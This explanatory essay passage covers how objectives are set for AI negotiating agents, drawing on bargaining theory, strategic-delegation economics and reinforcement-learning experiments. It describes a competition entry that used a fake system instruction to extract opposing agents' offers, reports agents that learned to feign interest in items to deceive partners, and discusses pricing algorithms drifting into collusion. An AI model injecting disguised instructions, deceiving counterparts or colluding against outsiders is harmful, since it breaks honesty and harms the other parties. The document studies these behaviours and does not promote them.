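# Objectives for automated negotiating agents that represent rival parties

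## What it means to give a negotiating agent an objective

An automated negotiating agent is software that bargains on behalf of someone else. It makes offers, responds to the other side's offers, and either closes a deal or walks away without one. The person, firm or state it represents is its principal, the economists' word for anyone who hands a task to a representative. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on what such software may do to markets, applies the word to anyone who deploys an AI agent, from a shopper with a digital assistant to a platform whose agents serve customers. When two principals with conflicting interests each send an agent, someone has to decide each agent's objective, which is what the agent is trying to achieve. The natural objective is to get as much as possible for its own side, but there are others, and small differences between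 objectives can change the outcome a great deal.

Companies already use agents of this kind, chiefly for buying. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) lists Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as using them for supplier deals at scale. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports that Walmart has used bots from the vendor Pactum to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers, though the evidence for that is Pactum's own website. Pactum (2026) also claims over 50 of the world's largest enterprises as users. In all these reports the software acts for the buyer. Negotiations with software on both sides are newer; *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) cites legal contracts in 2023 as an early case.

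### Three ways to state an objective

Researchers in automated negotiation usually write the objective as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible deal. Suppose a retailer and a supplier are negotiating a contract's price (low or high) and payment date (late or early). The retailer gives any contract 20 points, plus 15 if the price is low and 35 if it can pay late. The supplier also gives any contract 20 points, plus 35 if the price is high and 15 if payment is early. If they sign nothing, each gets 10 points. With the retailer's score listed first, a low price with late payment is worth (70, 20), a high price with late payment (55, 55), and a high price with early payment (20, 70).

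Larger negotiations are often set up the same way. In *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (Stern, Kraus and Sarne, 2022), each agent's utility is a weighted sum over the issues, and each agent knows only its own function. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) makes the standard assumption that every agent tries to maximise its own function, within the rules of the negotiation and with limited knowledge of what the others want. The retailer's agent, for example, does not know that the supplier cares more about the price than about the payment date, and has to work that out from the offers.

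A training reward works less directly. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays many practice negotiations and receives a number after each, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that the behaviour that led to high numbers becomes more frequent. The number can simply be the principal's score, but designers can include other things in it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists experiments in which an added motive, such as a dislike of unequal results or a penalty for inefficiency, made learning agents more cooperative in games where selfish play hurts everyone. After training, the agent no longer needs the number and negotiates using the habits it learned, which may not serve the objective against an unfamiliar opponent.

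With a language model, the principal can state the objective in ordinary words, usually in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the conversation begins. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 253 participants wrote prompts for agents, which then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times, all using GPT-4o-mini. Words are flexible, but they can fail to convey what the principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens: the principal may be unable to state their wishes fully or consistently, or the agent may misread what the principal did state. Both problems grow with the number of things the principal cares about. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed. Someone buying one cares about the commute, the schools, the layout, the neighbourhood and much else, and cannot realistically specify in a prompt how much of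 each they would give up for the others.

### Goal, manner and limits

Instructions in words also tend to mix the agent's goal, manner and limits, which a utility function keeps separate. The goal is what counts as success, such as the retailer's points. The manner is how the agent pursues that goal, such as whether it is friendly or cold, patient or pushy. Limits rule out certain deals or moves, however much they would help. For example, the agent might be told never to sign for less than 10 points, never to lie, and to ask before spending more than a set sum.

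Two prompts from the competition, reported by MIT Sloan, gave agents nearly the same goal but opposite manners. "The Art of the Deal" told its agent to "secure the best deal for yourself using ruthless tactics". "Therapist 2.0" told its agent to build rapport above all else, and then to use what it had learned by listening to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal". Both agents were out for their own side's gain. "The Art of the Deal" also told its agent that only winning matters, which could mean getting a high score or getting a higher score than the other side. Anyone writing a utility function has to choose between these readings, but a prompt can leave the choice open, and the two readings lead to very different behaviour.

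Vaccaro and colleagues rated each prompt separately for warmth and dominance, following a common view in psychology that a person can be high or low on either one independently. This is an improvement on a single scale from nice to nasty, but it does not fully separate an agent's manner from its aims. Their description of dominance includes a focus on self-interest as well as assertiveness, so a high rating may reflect how the agent talks, what it is trying to get, or both.

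Some limits protect the principal. The competition's standard instructions reminded every agent that it could walk away. The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports similar protections for shoppers, who can cap an agent's spending or require approval for each purchase. Other limits protect the counterpart. One competition entry, "Inject+Voss", used a message disguised as a system instruction to ask opposing agents for their offers, from opening to final, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Its goal was the ordinary one of claiming value, and a ban on deception would have ruled out the trick without changing that goal.

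### What there is to gain from a deal

The most important limit in bargaining theory is the reservation value. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) defines it as the least favourable proposal that is still better than ending without an agreement. *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) defines it as the utility a negotiator receives when there is no agreement. Under both definitions, the retailer and the supplier each have a floor of 10 points, and an agent that accepts less leaves its principal worse off than if there had been no agreement.

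A negotiation that ends without a deal is an impasse. A deal's joint surplus is the parties' total gain over an impasse. The even deal (55, 55) has a surplus of 45 + 45 = 90, while each lopsided deal has 60 + 10 = 70. The even deal has a larger surplus because each side gets the term it cares about most. The retailer pays late, and the supplier gets the high price. Negotiation scholars call this kind of trade across issues log-rolling.

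The fourth combination, a low price with early payment, gives each side the term it cares about less, with payoffs of (35, 35). That is better than an impasse, but both parties would gain by moving to the even deal. Such a move is a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one party ends up better off and none worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement. The other three deals all lie on it, since from any of them one side can gain only if the other loses. The frontier therefore rules out (35, 35) but doesn't determine which of the remaining three to choose.

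The best-known rule for making that choice is the Nash bargaining solution. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, treated bargaining as a two-person game that is not zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Among the deals that leave both sides at least as well off as an impasse, his solution is the one with the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

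where u₁ and u₂ are the two parties' scores from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are their scores from an impasse. The even deal comes to 45 × 45 = 2025, and each lopsided deal to 60 × 10 = 600. If either side gains nothing the product is zero, so it favours deals in which both gain substantially.

Nash showed that maximising the product of the parties' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. The deal must lie on the Pareto frontier. Parties in identical positions must get identical results. Changing the scale of one party's scores must not change the deal. Removing a deal that the rule would not have picked must not change the result either.

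### Four objectives for the same bargain

Now give the retailer's agent four different objectives. The relative score is the retailer's score minus the supplier's.

| Outcome (retailer, supplier) | Own score | Relative score | Sum of scores | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 20) | 70 | +50 | 90 | 600 |
| (55, 55) | 55 | 0 | 110 | 2025 |
| (20, 70) | 20 | −50 | 90 | 600 |
| Impasse (10, 10) | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

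An agent that maximises its own score ranks (70, 20) first, while a supplier's agent with the same kind of objective ranks (20, 70) first. Their rankings agree only in putting the impasse last, which gives two selfish agents a reason to settle. The table shows how an agent ranks outcomes, but the outcome it gets also depends on the other side.

An agent that maximises the sum of the two parties' payoffs and one that maximises the Nash product both rank the even deal first, but the two objectives can lead to different choices. If someone proposes a deal worth (5, 120), the sum-maximising agent accepts it because its total of 125 is the highest on offer, even though its principal ends up below the reservation value. The Nash solution excludes any deal that leaves a party below its reservation value, so it rules this one out.

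The sum also depends on the units. If all the supplier's scores are tripled, the deals become (70, 60), (55, 165) and (20, 210), with an impasse at (10, 30). The highest sum is now 230, for the deal that suits the supplier best, although nothing about the contract has changed. The Nash product still selects the even deal. Because utility functions are private, a party facing a sum-maximiser has a reason to exaggerate its scores. Stern and colleagues observe that an agent which reveals its preferences may be reporting them honestly or may be trying to lure the others into a deal that suits it, and nobody can tell which. Inflating the units doesn't change which deal the Nash product selects, but overstating what a party could get elsewhere can. If the retailer convincingly claims to have 52 points waiting with another supplier, the products under the original scores become 18 × 10 = 180 for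 the (70, 20) deal and 3 × 45 = 135 for the even one, so the Nash product selects the deal that favours the retailer.

An objective can also combine an agent's own score with the average score of all parties. The agent that Stern and colleagues built puts a weight w on the average and the remaining weight on its own score. For the retailer's agent, the (70, 20) deal is then worth 70 − 25w and the even deal is worth 55 whatever the weight, so the agent prefers the even deal only when w exceeds 0.6. An agent could thus give slightly more weight to the average than to its own score and still push for the lopsided deal. Research competitions have had to make the same choice of objective when they rank agents. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, founded in 2010, judged entries on their own scores alone until 2014, and since then has also judged them on the average score of all parties.

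### How a relative score produces hostility

The relative column differs from the others. The even deal brings the retailer 45 points more than an impasse, but the agent counts this as no gain because the supplier also gains 45. The (20, 70) deal brings the retailer 10 points more than an impasse, but the agent ranks it below an impasse. In effect, the objective changes the reservation value, so the agent rejects deals its principal ought to accept.

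Maximizing the relative score also rewards the agent for harming the other side. Say the agent can give up 5 of the retailer's points to reduce the supplier's score by 10, perhaps by tying up a shipment in pointless inspections. Starting from the even deal at (55, 55), this leads to (50, 45). The retailer's own score falls by 5, the sum by 15, and the Nash product from 2025 to 1400, so an agent with any of those objectives would not use the inspections. But the relative score rises from 0 to 5. The agent even ranks an impasse followed by this attack, at (5, 0), above the even deal. It may do all this courteously and without being told to be aggressive, because its objective subtracts the supplier's score from the retailer's.

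The problem is worse when both agents care about relative payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that relative payoffs turn any pair of scores (u₁, u₂) into (u₁ − u₂, u₂ − u₁). These always sum to zero, so any two-person game becomes zero-sum. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) use the same fact in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* to study rivalry in duopolies, arms races and other familiar games. For the retailer and the supplier, the joint surplus of 90 no longer counts toward either agent's objective, and no deal exists that both agents rank above an impasse.

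A weaker version of the relative-score objective can still make an agent reject a profitable deal. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) discusses a definition of spite as the willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more, with a "degree of spite" β between 0 and 1. The player's payoff becomes its own score minus β times the other's, so β = 1 gives the full relative score. In the supplier negotiation, the agent would pay 5 to cost the supplier 10 once β exceeds one half, but it would already prefer an impasse to the (20, 70) deal once β exceeds one sixth.

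Selfish agents can also have a reason to care about the gap. Suppose the two sides can divide 110 points freely and split the surplus equally. With an impasse at (10, 10), each would get 55. If the retailer can credibly threaten to make the impasse (5, 0), each side gets its impasse score plus half of the remaining 105, which is 57.5 for the retailer and 52.5 for the supplier. Hargreaves Heap and Seven trace this logic to Nash's 1953 model, in which, if the parties can transfer utility freely, the best threats are the strategies that are safest in the game of relative payoffs. However, a selfish agent makes a threat to get a better deal and loses by carrying it out, whereas a relative agent gains by carrying it out.

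Zero-sum behaviour does not always hurt the party that practises it, either. Hargreaves Heap and Seven mainly study maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. The rule suits zero-sum games, and they ask what happens when people use it everywhere. They construct games with room for mutual gain in which two maximin players both do better than two players in a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone). They add that maximin on relative payoffs is not always harmful either. Their constructions prove that such games exist, but not how often real negotiations resemble them. Intuitively, though, zero-sum behaviour could help a retailer, because a supplier who knows that the retailer's agent will refuse (20, 70) may stop asking for it. This is the idea behind strategic delegation, which means giving an agent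 an objective different from one's own to change how the other side behaves.

### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of agents by how much the agents' goals overlap and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Conflict, in their usage, is any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose goals partly agree and partly clash. This is much broader than hostility. An impasse between the retailer and the supplier is conflict, and so is the (35, 35) deal. Delay can also be conflict. In the set-up of Stern and colleagues, scores shrink as the rounds go by, and with a discount factor of 0.5 the even deal is worth only 27.5 to each side if they sign it in the final round. The (20, 70) deal is not conflict, because it lies on the frontier, though the retailer may resent it.

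Hammond and colleagues stress that an agent can serve its own principal faithfully and still end up in conflict if the principals' interests diverge. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) shows formally that even if each principal controls its agent perfectly, the principals' combined welfare can fall arbitrarily far short of the best possible in the game's only Nash equilibrium. Making the agents' preferences more alike is not enough either, because the agents also need the ability to work together. Zlotkin's earlier *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* is more hopeful, showing that agents in fundamental conflict may still agree to cooperate up to a certain point.

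Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to fit their actions together. Suppose both agents maximise the sum and the even deal is unavailable. The two lopsided deals are equally good, at 90. If the agents must commit at the same moment and each picks a different deal, they reach an impasse worth 20. Hammond and colleagues tested a driving version of this problem. They trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which have drivers pull over to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models were variants of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Hammond and colleagues expect such problems to shrink as systems get better at communicating, but they are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, which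 greater capability may make worse.

Collusion is cooperation that harms someone outside it. For example, two suppliers' agents that each bargain with the same retailer might both hold out for a high price, which harms the retailer. The sum and the Nash product, the objectives that looked best in the table, can become a liability here because they include only the parties whose scores go into them. Two suppliers' agents that maximise their joint result therefore have an incentive to fix prices, and they can do so without any recognisable intention to collude. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Investigators found that adoption raised margins by 28% in duopolies.

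## Owners who reward managers for something other than profit

Long before software could negotiate on anyone's behalf, economists worked out when strategic delegation benefits the party that delegates. They did this first for human intermediaries and later for the hired managers of competing firms.

### A delegate who cannot concede

The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Announcing that he won't go higher achieves little, because the seller knows he would rather pay more than lose the house. Schelling's answer is to make the announcement true, for example by making the buyer an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. A seller who knows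 this, and who would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, has to take the offer.

Schelling saw two ways to make such a commitment through a bargaining agent. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard or impossible to change, or can use an agent with interests of its own. For example, an insurance company's threat to sue over an accident is more believable than a motorist's, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. Either way, the other side must be able to see the commitment, or the principal gives up flexibility without gaining anything.

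The commitment also has to survive attempts to undo it. Schelling considered a buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. The third party would collect nothing at that price, so it does better by accepting the offer. A commitment is weaker when someone who can release the agent from it can be persuaded to do so, which is why it helps if the board cannot meet.

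### Two firms and their sales managers

In 1985 the economists John Vickers and Chaim Fershtman each applied the idea to competing firms. Its standard form comes from two 1987 articles, Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*. Both study owners who care only about profit but can choose what their managers pursue.

Fershtman and Judd's game has two stages. First, the two owners simultaneously choose contracts for their managers. Then the managers, who know both contracts, simultaneously choose how much to produce. Each manager maximises

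α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

where α is the weight that the owner puts on profit. Since profit is revenue minus cost, this is the same as revenue minus α times cost. The manager therefore behaves like a profit maximiser who believes that production costs only a fraction α of what it really costs. With α = 1 the manager counts the full cost, and with α = 0 the manager ignores it.

Say the market price is 15 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 3 to make. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the first manager maximises (15 − q₁ − q₂ − 3α₁) × q₁, and the best choice is

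q₁ = (15 − 3α₁ − q₂) / 2

The second manager's choice has the same form. Each manager produces half a unit less for every extra unit the other firm produces, and the whole argument depends on this response.

If both owners reward profit alone, each manager produces (12 − q) / 2, where q is the other firm's output. Both outputs satisfy this formula when each firm produces 4. The price is then 7, the margin on each unit is 4, and each firm earns 16.

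If the first owner instead rewards sales alone, that manager produces (15 − q₂) / 2 while the rival still produces (12 − q₁) / 2, which gives outputs of 6 and 3. The price falls to 6 and the margin to 3, so the firms earn 18 and 9. The first owner earns more than with a manager who maximizes profit.

The firm gains only because the rival cuts its output from 4 units to 3. If the rival had kept producing 4, the sales manager would have produced 5.5, the price would have been 5.5, and the firm would have earned 13.75, less than the original 16. No other contract would earn the first owner more. Because the rival responds to any q₁ by producing (12 − q₁) / 2, the firm earns q₁ × (12 − q₁) / 2, which is highest when q₁ is 6. Economists call a firm in this position a Stackelberg leader, one that commits to a quantity first and lets its rival adjust.

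But the second owner can do the same. When the rival's manager has a weight of α₂, the first firm's most profitable output is 4.5 + 1.5α₂, which its owner gets by setting α₁ = (1 − α₂) / 4. The same rule gives the second owner's best weight. Both owners have chosen their best weights only when α₁ = α₂ = 0.2. Each manager then maximises 0.2 × profit + 0.8 × sales and treats the unit cost as 0.6. Each firm produces 4.8, the price is 5.4, and each earns 2.4 × 4.8 = 11.52.

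The table gives an owner's profit for each pair of contracts, where "mixed" means 0.2 on profit and 0.8 on sales.

| | Rival's manager maximises profit | Rival's manager has the mixed contract |
|---|---|---|
| Own manager maximises profit | 16 | 10.24 |
| Own manager has the mixed contract | 17.92 | 11.52 |

The mixed contract pays better in both columns, but if both owners choose it, each earns 11.52 instead of the 16 they would earn if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has an option that is better whatever the other does, but both do worse when both take it than when neither does. Customers gain because the price drops from 7 to 5.4.

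The owners could do better than 16 if they restrained output together. With 3 units each, the price is 9 and each firm earns 18. They could write this into the contracts, since a weight of 2 on profit and −1 on sales makes a manager produce 3 units. But an owner who saw the rival sign such a contract could respond with a weight of −0.25 on profit and earn about 28, while the rival would earn less than 3.

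A manager who maximises the firm's profit lead over its rival does even more damage in this market. That manager produces 6 whatever the rival does. Against a profit maximiser, this earns 18 to the rival's 9, the same as a pure sales manager would earn. But two managers with this relative objective produce 12 units between them, which drives the price down to the cost of 3 and leaves neither firm any profit, whereas two pure sales managers would earn 10 each.

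An owner could instead order the manager to produce a fixed amount. If each owner orders 4 units, neither can influence the other's manager, and each firm's profit returns to 16. Fershtman and Judd concede that this outcome is more plausible in a market with no uncertainty, because both owners prefer it. Their own result depends on owners not knowing demand or costs when they write the contract, and therefore wanting the manager to be free to respond to whatever happens. It also depends on there being few firms. As the number grows, each firm has less influence over the others, and the best weight on profit approaches 1.

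Laboratory evidence for the quantity game is discouraging. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners could offer their managers a profit contract or one with an added sales bonus, and they rarely chose the bonus. They were right to avoid it, because when the two managers had different contracts, they did not produce the quantities that the theory implies. A sales bonus costs the owner money unless it leads the rival to produce less.

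### Why price competition rewards mildness

The direction of the advantage depends on how the rival reacts. Suppose instead that the two firms sell similar but not identical products and compete by setting prices. The first firm sells 36 − 2p₁ + p₂ units, the second sells 36 − 2p₂ + p₁, and each unit again costs 3. The first manager's best price is

p₁ = (36 + 6α₁ + p₂) / 4

When firms compete on price, if one charges more, the other's best response is to charge more too. An owner therefore wants a manager whom the rival expects to charge high prices.

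Two profit maximisers charge 14 and earn 242 each. If one owner instead tells its manager to put a weight of 1.5 on profit and −0.5 on sales, the manager acts as if production cost more than it does and raises the price to 14.80. The rival, still maximising profit, raises its price to 14.20. The first firm then earns about 243 and the rival about 251. If both owners use this contract, which is each one's best choice against the other, both firms charge 15 and earn 252.

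Each owner gains from its own mildness and gains more from its rival's, so the owners face no dilemma. Their customers pay higher prices as a result. Sklivas describes the resulting behaviour as closer to collusion than ordinary price competition would be, and the owners reach this outcome without any agreement.

Fershtman and Judd draw a general rule from the two cases: an owner should distort the manager's incentives in whichever direction leads rival managers to act in ways that help the owner. For example, if heavy advertising would make rivals advertise less, the owner should reward advertising. The rule is useful only to an owner who knows how rivals will react. An owner who guesses wrong can end up worse off than if the manager had simply maximised profit.

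### Two delegates who each need 60

Bargaining resembles the quantity game in that when one side credibly demands more, the other side's best response is to take less. But excessive demands in bargaining can destroy the whole surplus.

Suppose two principals have 100 points to divide and get nothing without a deal. Each can send a flexible agent or a tough one that must obtain at least 60. The agents recognise each other's limits once they start talking, but the principals must choose their agents before then. Two flexible agents split the points evenly. A tough agent facing a flexible one gets 60 and leaves 40. Two tough agents need 120 points between them, so they reach no deal and both principals get nothing, even though each agent has followed its instructions.

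The best response to a tough agent is a flexible one, which earns 40 instead of nothing, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Each principal would like to be the only one with a tough agent, so it helps to commit first and to make sure the other side knows. Schelling's seller can defeat the $16,000 buyer by making a binding demand for $19,000 before the buyer commits. If the two sides bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale.

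When neither principal can move first, each may have to choose its agent at random. If each sends a tough agent one time in five, a tough agent earns 60 × 0.8 = 48 on average, and a flexible one earns 40 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.8 = 48, so neither principal can do better by changing its own odds. Both average 48 instead of the 50 they would get if both sent flexible agents, and one negotiation in 25 fails because both agents are tough.

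An agent that is penalized for conceding but can still do so may do less harm than one with an absolute floor. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models the ability to commit as coming from what a bargainer loses by backing down. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. When the loss from backing down is very large, the model's only prediction is the Kalai solution, which divides the gains from a deal in a fixed proportion. Dutta also finds equilibria with delay, so penalizing concessions does not guarantee a quick settlement.

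### Contracts the other side cannot see

All of this assumes that each side knows what the other's agent is trying to do. In the quantity game, the first owner might announce a pure sales contract that the rival cannot check. If the rival believes the announcement, its manager produces 3. The first owner's best move is then to secretly give its own manager an ordinary profit contract. That manager produces 4.5 and the firm earns 20.25, more than the 18 it would earn by keeping its word. The rival can work this out, so it should not believe the announcement. The only outcome consistent with this reasoning is the original one, in which each firm produces 4 units and earns a profit of 16.

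*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) generalized this. Secret contracts do not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz also showed that a secret contract can still work as a commitment when those conditions fail.

Delegation can also work if the rival can see that a principal has hired someone but can't see the contract. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) uses a game in which one player proposes a division of $6 and the other accepts or rejects it. A low offer gives the responder $1 and a high offer gives $5. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. Suppose the responder can instead hire a delegate,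 under either a weak contract that pays for accepting any offer or a tough one that pays for rejecting low offers and accepting high ones. The proposer sees only that there is a delegate. Hiring a delegate under a weak contract would waste money, so a proposer who assumes that the responder is sensible should infer that the contract is tough, and offer $5. The responder gains from hiring if the delegate's pay and the cost of hiring total less than $4.

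People in a laboratory did something close to the opposite of what this reasoning predicts. In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran an ultimatum experiment and found that responders who used an unobserved delegate ended up with a smaller share. Proposers thought the delegate would be more willing than the responder to accept a harsh offer. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, even though the delegate could not serve as a commitment. Both findings suggest that a go-between changes what people expect and tolerate, apart from any effect of the contract.

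The best evidence from real firms comes from a legal change in 2006 and 2007 that required US public companies to describe their executives' pay in detail. In *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, Bloomfield (2018) tested whether this led firms to use pay as a commitment. He looked at industries where firms respond to an aggressive rival by pulling back, as in the quantity game. Before disclosure, roughly 15% of firms in these industries tied the chief executive's pay to revenue. In the first year of disclosure, about another 10% did so for the first time. These new adopters made up over 15% of firms with above-median market shares and under 7% of the rest, which fits the theory, since a small firm has little influence on its rivals. Bloomfield found no similar change in industries that resemble the price game.

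Rivals also seemed to respond. Once pay was public, a one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' use of revenue-based pay was associated with a 2.6% fall in a firm's own production costs, which Bloomfield reads as a cut in output. He found no such link before disclosure. That timing makes the evidence fairly persuasive, though he acknowledges that sorting industries into the two types is notoriously hard and that he cannot entirely rule out other explanations for the trend.

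Visible contracts can do more than make each side aggressive. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that when the players know each other's contracts, every Pareto optimal outcome of a game can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the version played through delegates (subgame-perfect means that no player relies on a threat it would not carry out). The visible contracts in the duopoly made both owners poorer because they were restricted to a weighted sum of profit and sales, while this result allows a wider range of contracts.

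A contract could pay the manager a fixed fee if the firm earns at least 18 and nothing otherwise. Since the two firms can earn at most 36 between them, two managers with this contract can both collect the fee only if each produces 3, the outcome of joint restraint. If one owner switches to an aggressive contract, the other firm's manager may lose any chance of the fee and then has nothing to lose by flooding the market. That possibility could deter the switch, but a manager with no hope of the fee also has no reason to punish anyone, and a full proof has to deal with that. "Efficient" in this result also means efficient for the players. Producing 3 units each benefits the owners but raises the price for customers from 7 to 9.

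### Can a rival verify a software agent's objective?

A counterpart usually sees only the offers and messages that a software agent sends. The retailer could share its agent's system prompt, but the supplier cannot tell whether the model received that text. The retailer therefore has the same temptation as the owner who announces a sales contract, which is to announce one objective and use another. Even if the supplier could verify the prompt, it could not be sure of the agent's objective, because the agent may misread its instructions. If the agent was trained by reinforcement learning, the reward shaped its habits but plays no part in the negotiation itself, so even a supplier with full access to the software would have to infer the objective from the agent's behavior.

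A retailer can also rewrite its agent's prompt in seconds, whereas Schelling's board could not meet for months. A supplier who meets a stubborn agent can therefore wait or ask to speak to a human. To make the stubbornness credible, the retailer would have to give up its ability to intervene, perhaps by leaving the instructions with an outside host until the deadline passes. Enforceable contracts between the agents themselves would be another way to make it credible.

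The inference that Koçkesen and Ok rely on is also weak here. A proposer who sees a human delegate can ask why the responder paid for one. Saving staff time is an obvious reason for a company to send software to negotiate with thousands of suppliers, so the decision reveals little about how tough the agent is.

Repeated dealings offer more hope of revealing an agent's true incentives. Fershtman and Judd expected managers to learn each other's incentives over time, and *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1993) lists repetition and the probability of being observed among the factors that determine whether hidden delegation can benefit an owner. An agent that negotiates with thousands of suppliers leaves a long record, and suppliers can tell each other how it behaved. But the reputation it builds applies to a particular version of the software, which the company can replace without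 telling anyone.

A principal also has good reasons to conceal part of what its agent knows. The retailer wants the supplier to see that its agent will refuse anything below 55 points, but not that the retailer itself would accept 10. A prompt that contains both numbers is dangerous to reveal, so a principal would have to disclose its agent's limit while keeping its own reservation value private. The "Inject+Voss" entry in the prompt-writing competition tried to extract this sort of information. Proposals for instructions that leave every principal at least as well off face the same verification problem. If suppliers' agents could verify each other's objectives, they could use that ability to avoid an impasse with the retailer, or to keep the prices it pays high.

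## Agents trained on their own score, a relative score or a shared score

The managers in Fershtman and Judd's duopoly knew the terms of their contracts, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning is not told its objective. It has only the behaviour that its training reward produced, which also depends on the opponents it trained against.

### Haggling over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook's AI research group to divide a small pile of books, hats and balls by chatting in English. Each pile has five to seven items, and each side has private values for them that add up to 10 points. Every item is worth something to at least one side and some are worth something to both, so the two sides cannot both score 10. If they don't agree, both score 0.

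The agents first learned by imitation. The researchers paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to play the game with each other, and trained a neural network on the resulting 5,808 conversations to predict what a person would write next. This model wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

The researchers then tried two ways of making the agent pursue points. In the first, reinforcement learning, the agent negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitation model and received its own score as the reward. The copy had to stay fixed because when both sides learned, their messages drifted away from English. In the second, the agent planned during the conversation. Before each message, it drafted ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the candidate with the best average score for itself.

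An agent with both improvements scored 8.3 points to the imitation model's 4.2 and reached a deal in 94.4% of conversations. People were less willing than the imitation model to accept the agent's terms. The averages below count a failed negotiation as 0.

| Agent | Agent's score | Human partner's score | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
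| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both improvements is the only one that outscored its human partners, and it averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal. But it failed to reach one so often that its overall average was no better than that of the agent it was meant to replace, which gave in too easily. Its partners also averaged 1.6 points less than that agent's partners. The agent that only plans is the better choice for a principal who wants the most points, and it also produced the highest total for the two sides. The agent with both improvements is the best choice only for a principal who wants to beat the other side, even though its reward gave no weight to the other side's score.

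Rephrasing the same demand turn after turn worked well on the imitation model the agent trained against, so the agent did it a lot. But people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Lewis and colleagues point out that neither the training nor the planning captured this, since both used the imitation model as a stand-in for a person. The agent also often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which its partners found frustrating. Still, the deals it closed were usually efficient, with 82.4% of its agreements with people on the Pareto frontier, compared with 66.2% for the imitation model.

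The agents also learned to feign interest in things they did not value. In one conversation, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent and everything else was worth nothing. The agent offered its partner the ball and asked for the rest, including the four books. When the partner refused, the agent gave up the books and kept the hats, scoring a perfect 10 to the partner's 6. The partner had also bluffed, claiming that the ball was worth nothing when it was worth 2 points.

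Lewis and colleagues call this deceit and stress that nobody designed it. They argue that an agent trained to imitate people would rarely deceive, because the people in the training data were generally honest, but an agent that maximises its score will deceive if that raises the score. They report numerous cases but not how often it happened. Feigned interest is also hard to distinguish from plain greed, since an agent that starts by demanding nearly everything will always have something to concede that is worthless to it.

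Agents may learn to deceive without a selfish reward. *Emergent Deception from Semi-Cooperative Negotiations*, an unreviewed 2023 hackathon report by Elias, Liu and Wang, found examples of GPT-4 feigning interest in worthless items in the same game, though it was neither trained on negotiation scores nor told to deceive. The report also describes the 2017 data as containing many deceptive examples, which conflicts with the original account. If the report is right, models can learn the tactic from human text, and a selfish reward only reinforces it.

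### What selfish and prosocial agents have to say to each other

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, gave a similar game to agents that began with no language. The items were peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each agent again had private values for them. The reward for agent A had the form

αR_A + βR_B

where R_A and R_B are the two agents' scores from the deal. Selfish agents had α = 1 and β = 0. Prosocial agents had α = β = 1, so both received the sum. A full relative score would set β to −1, which the experiment did not include.

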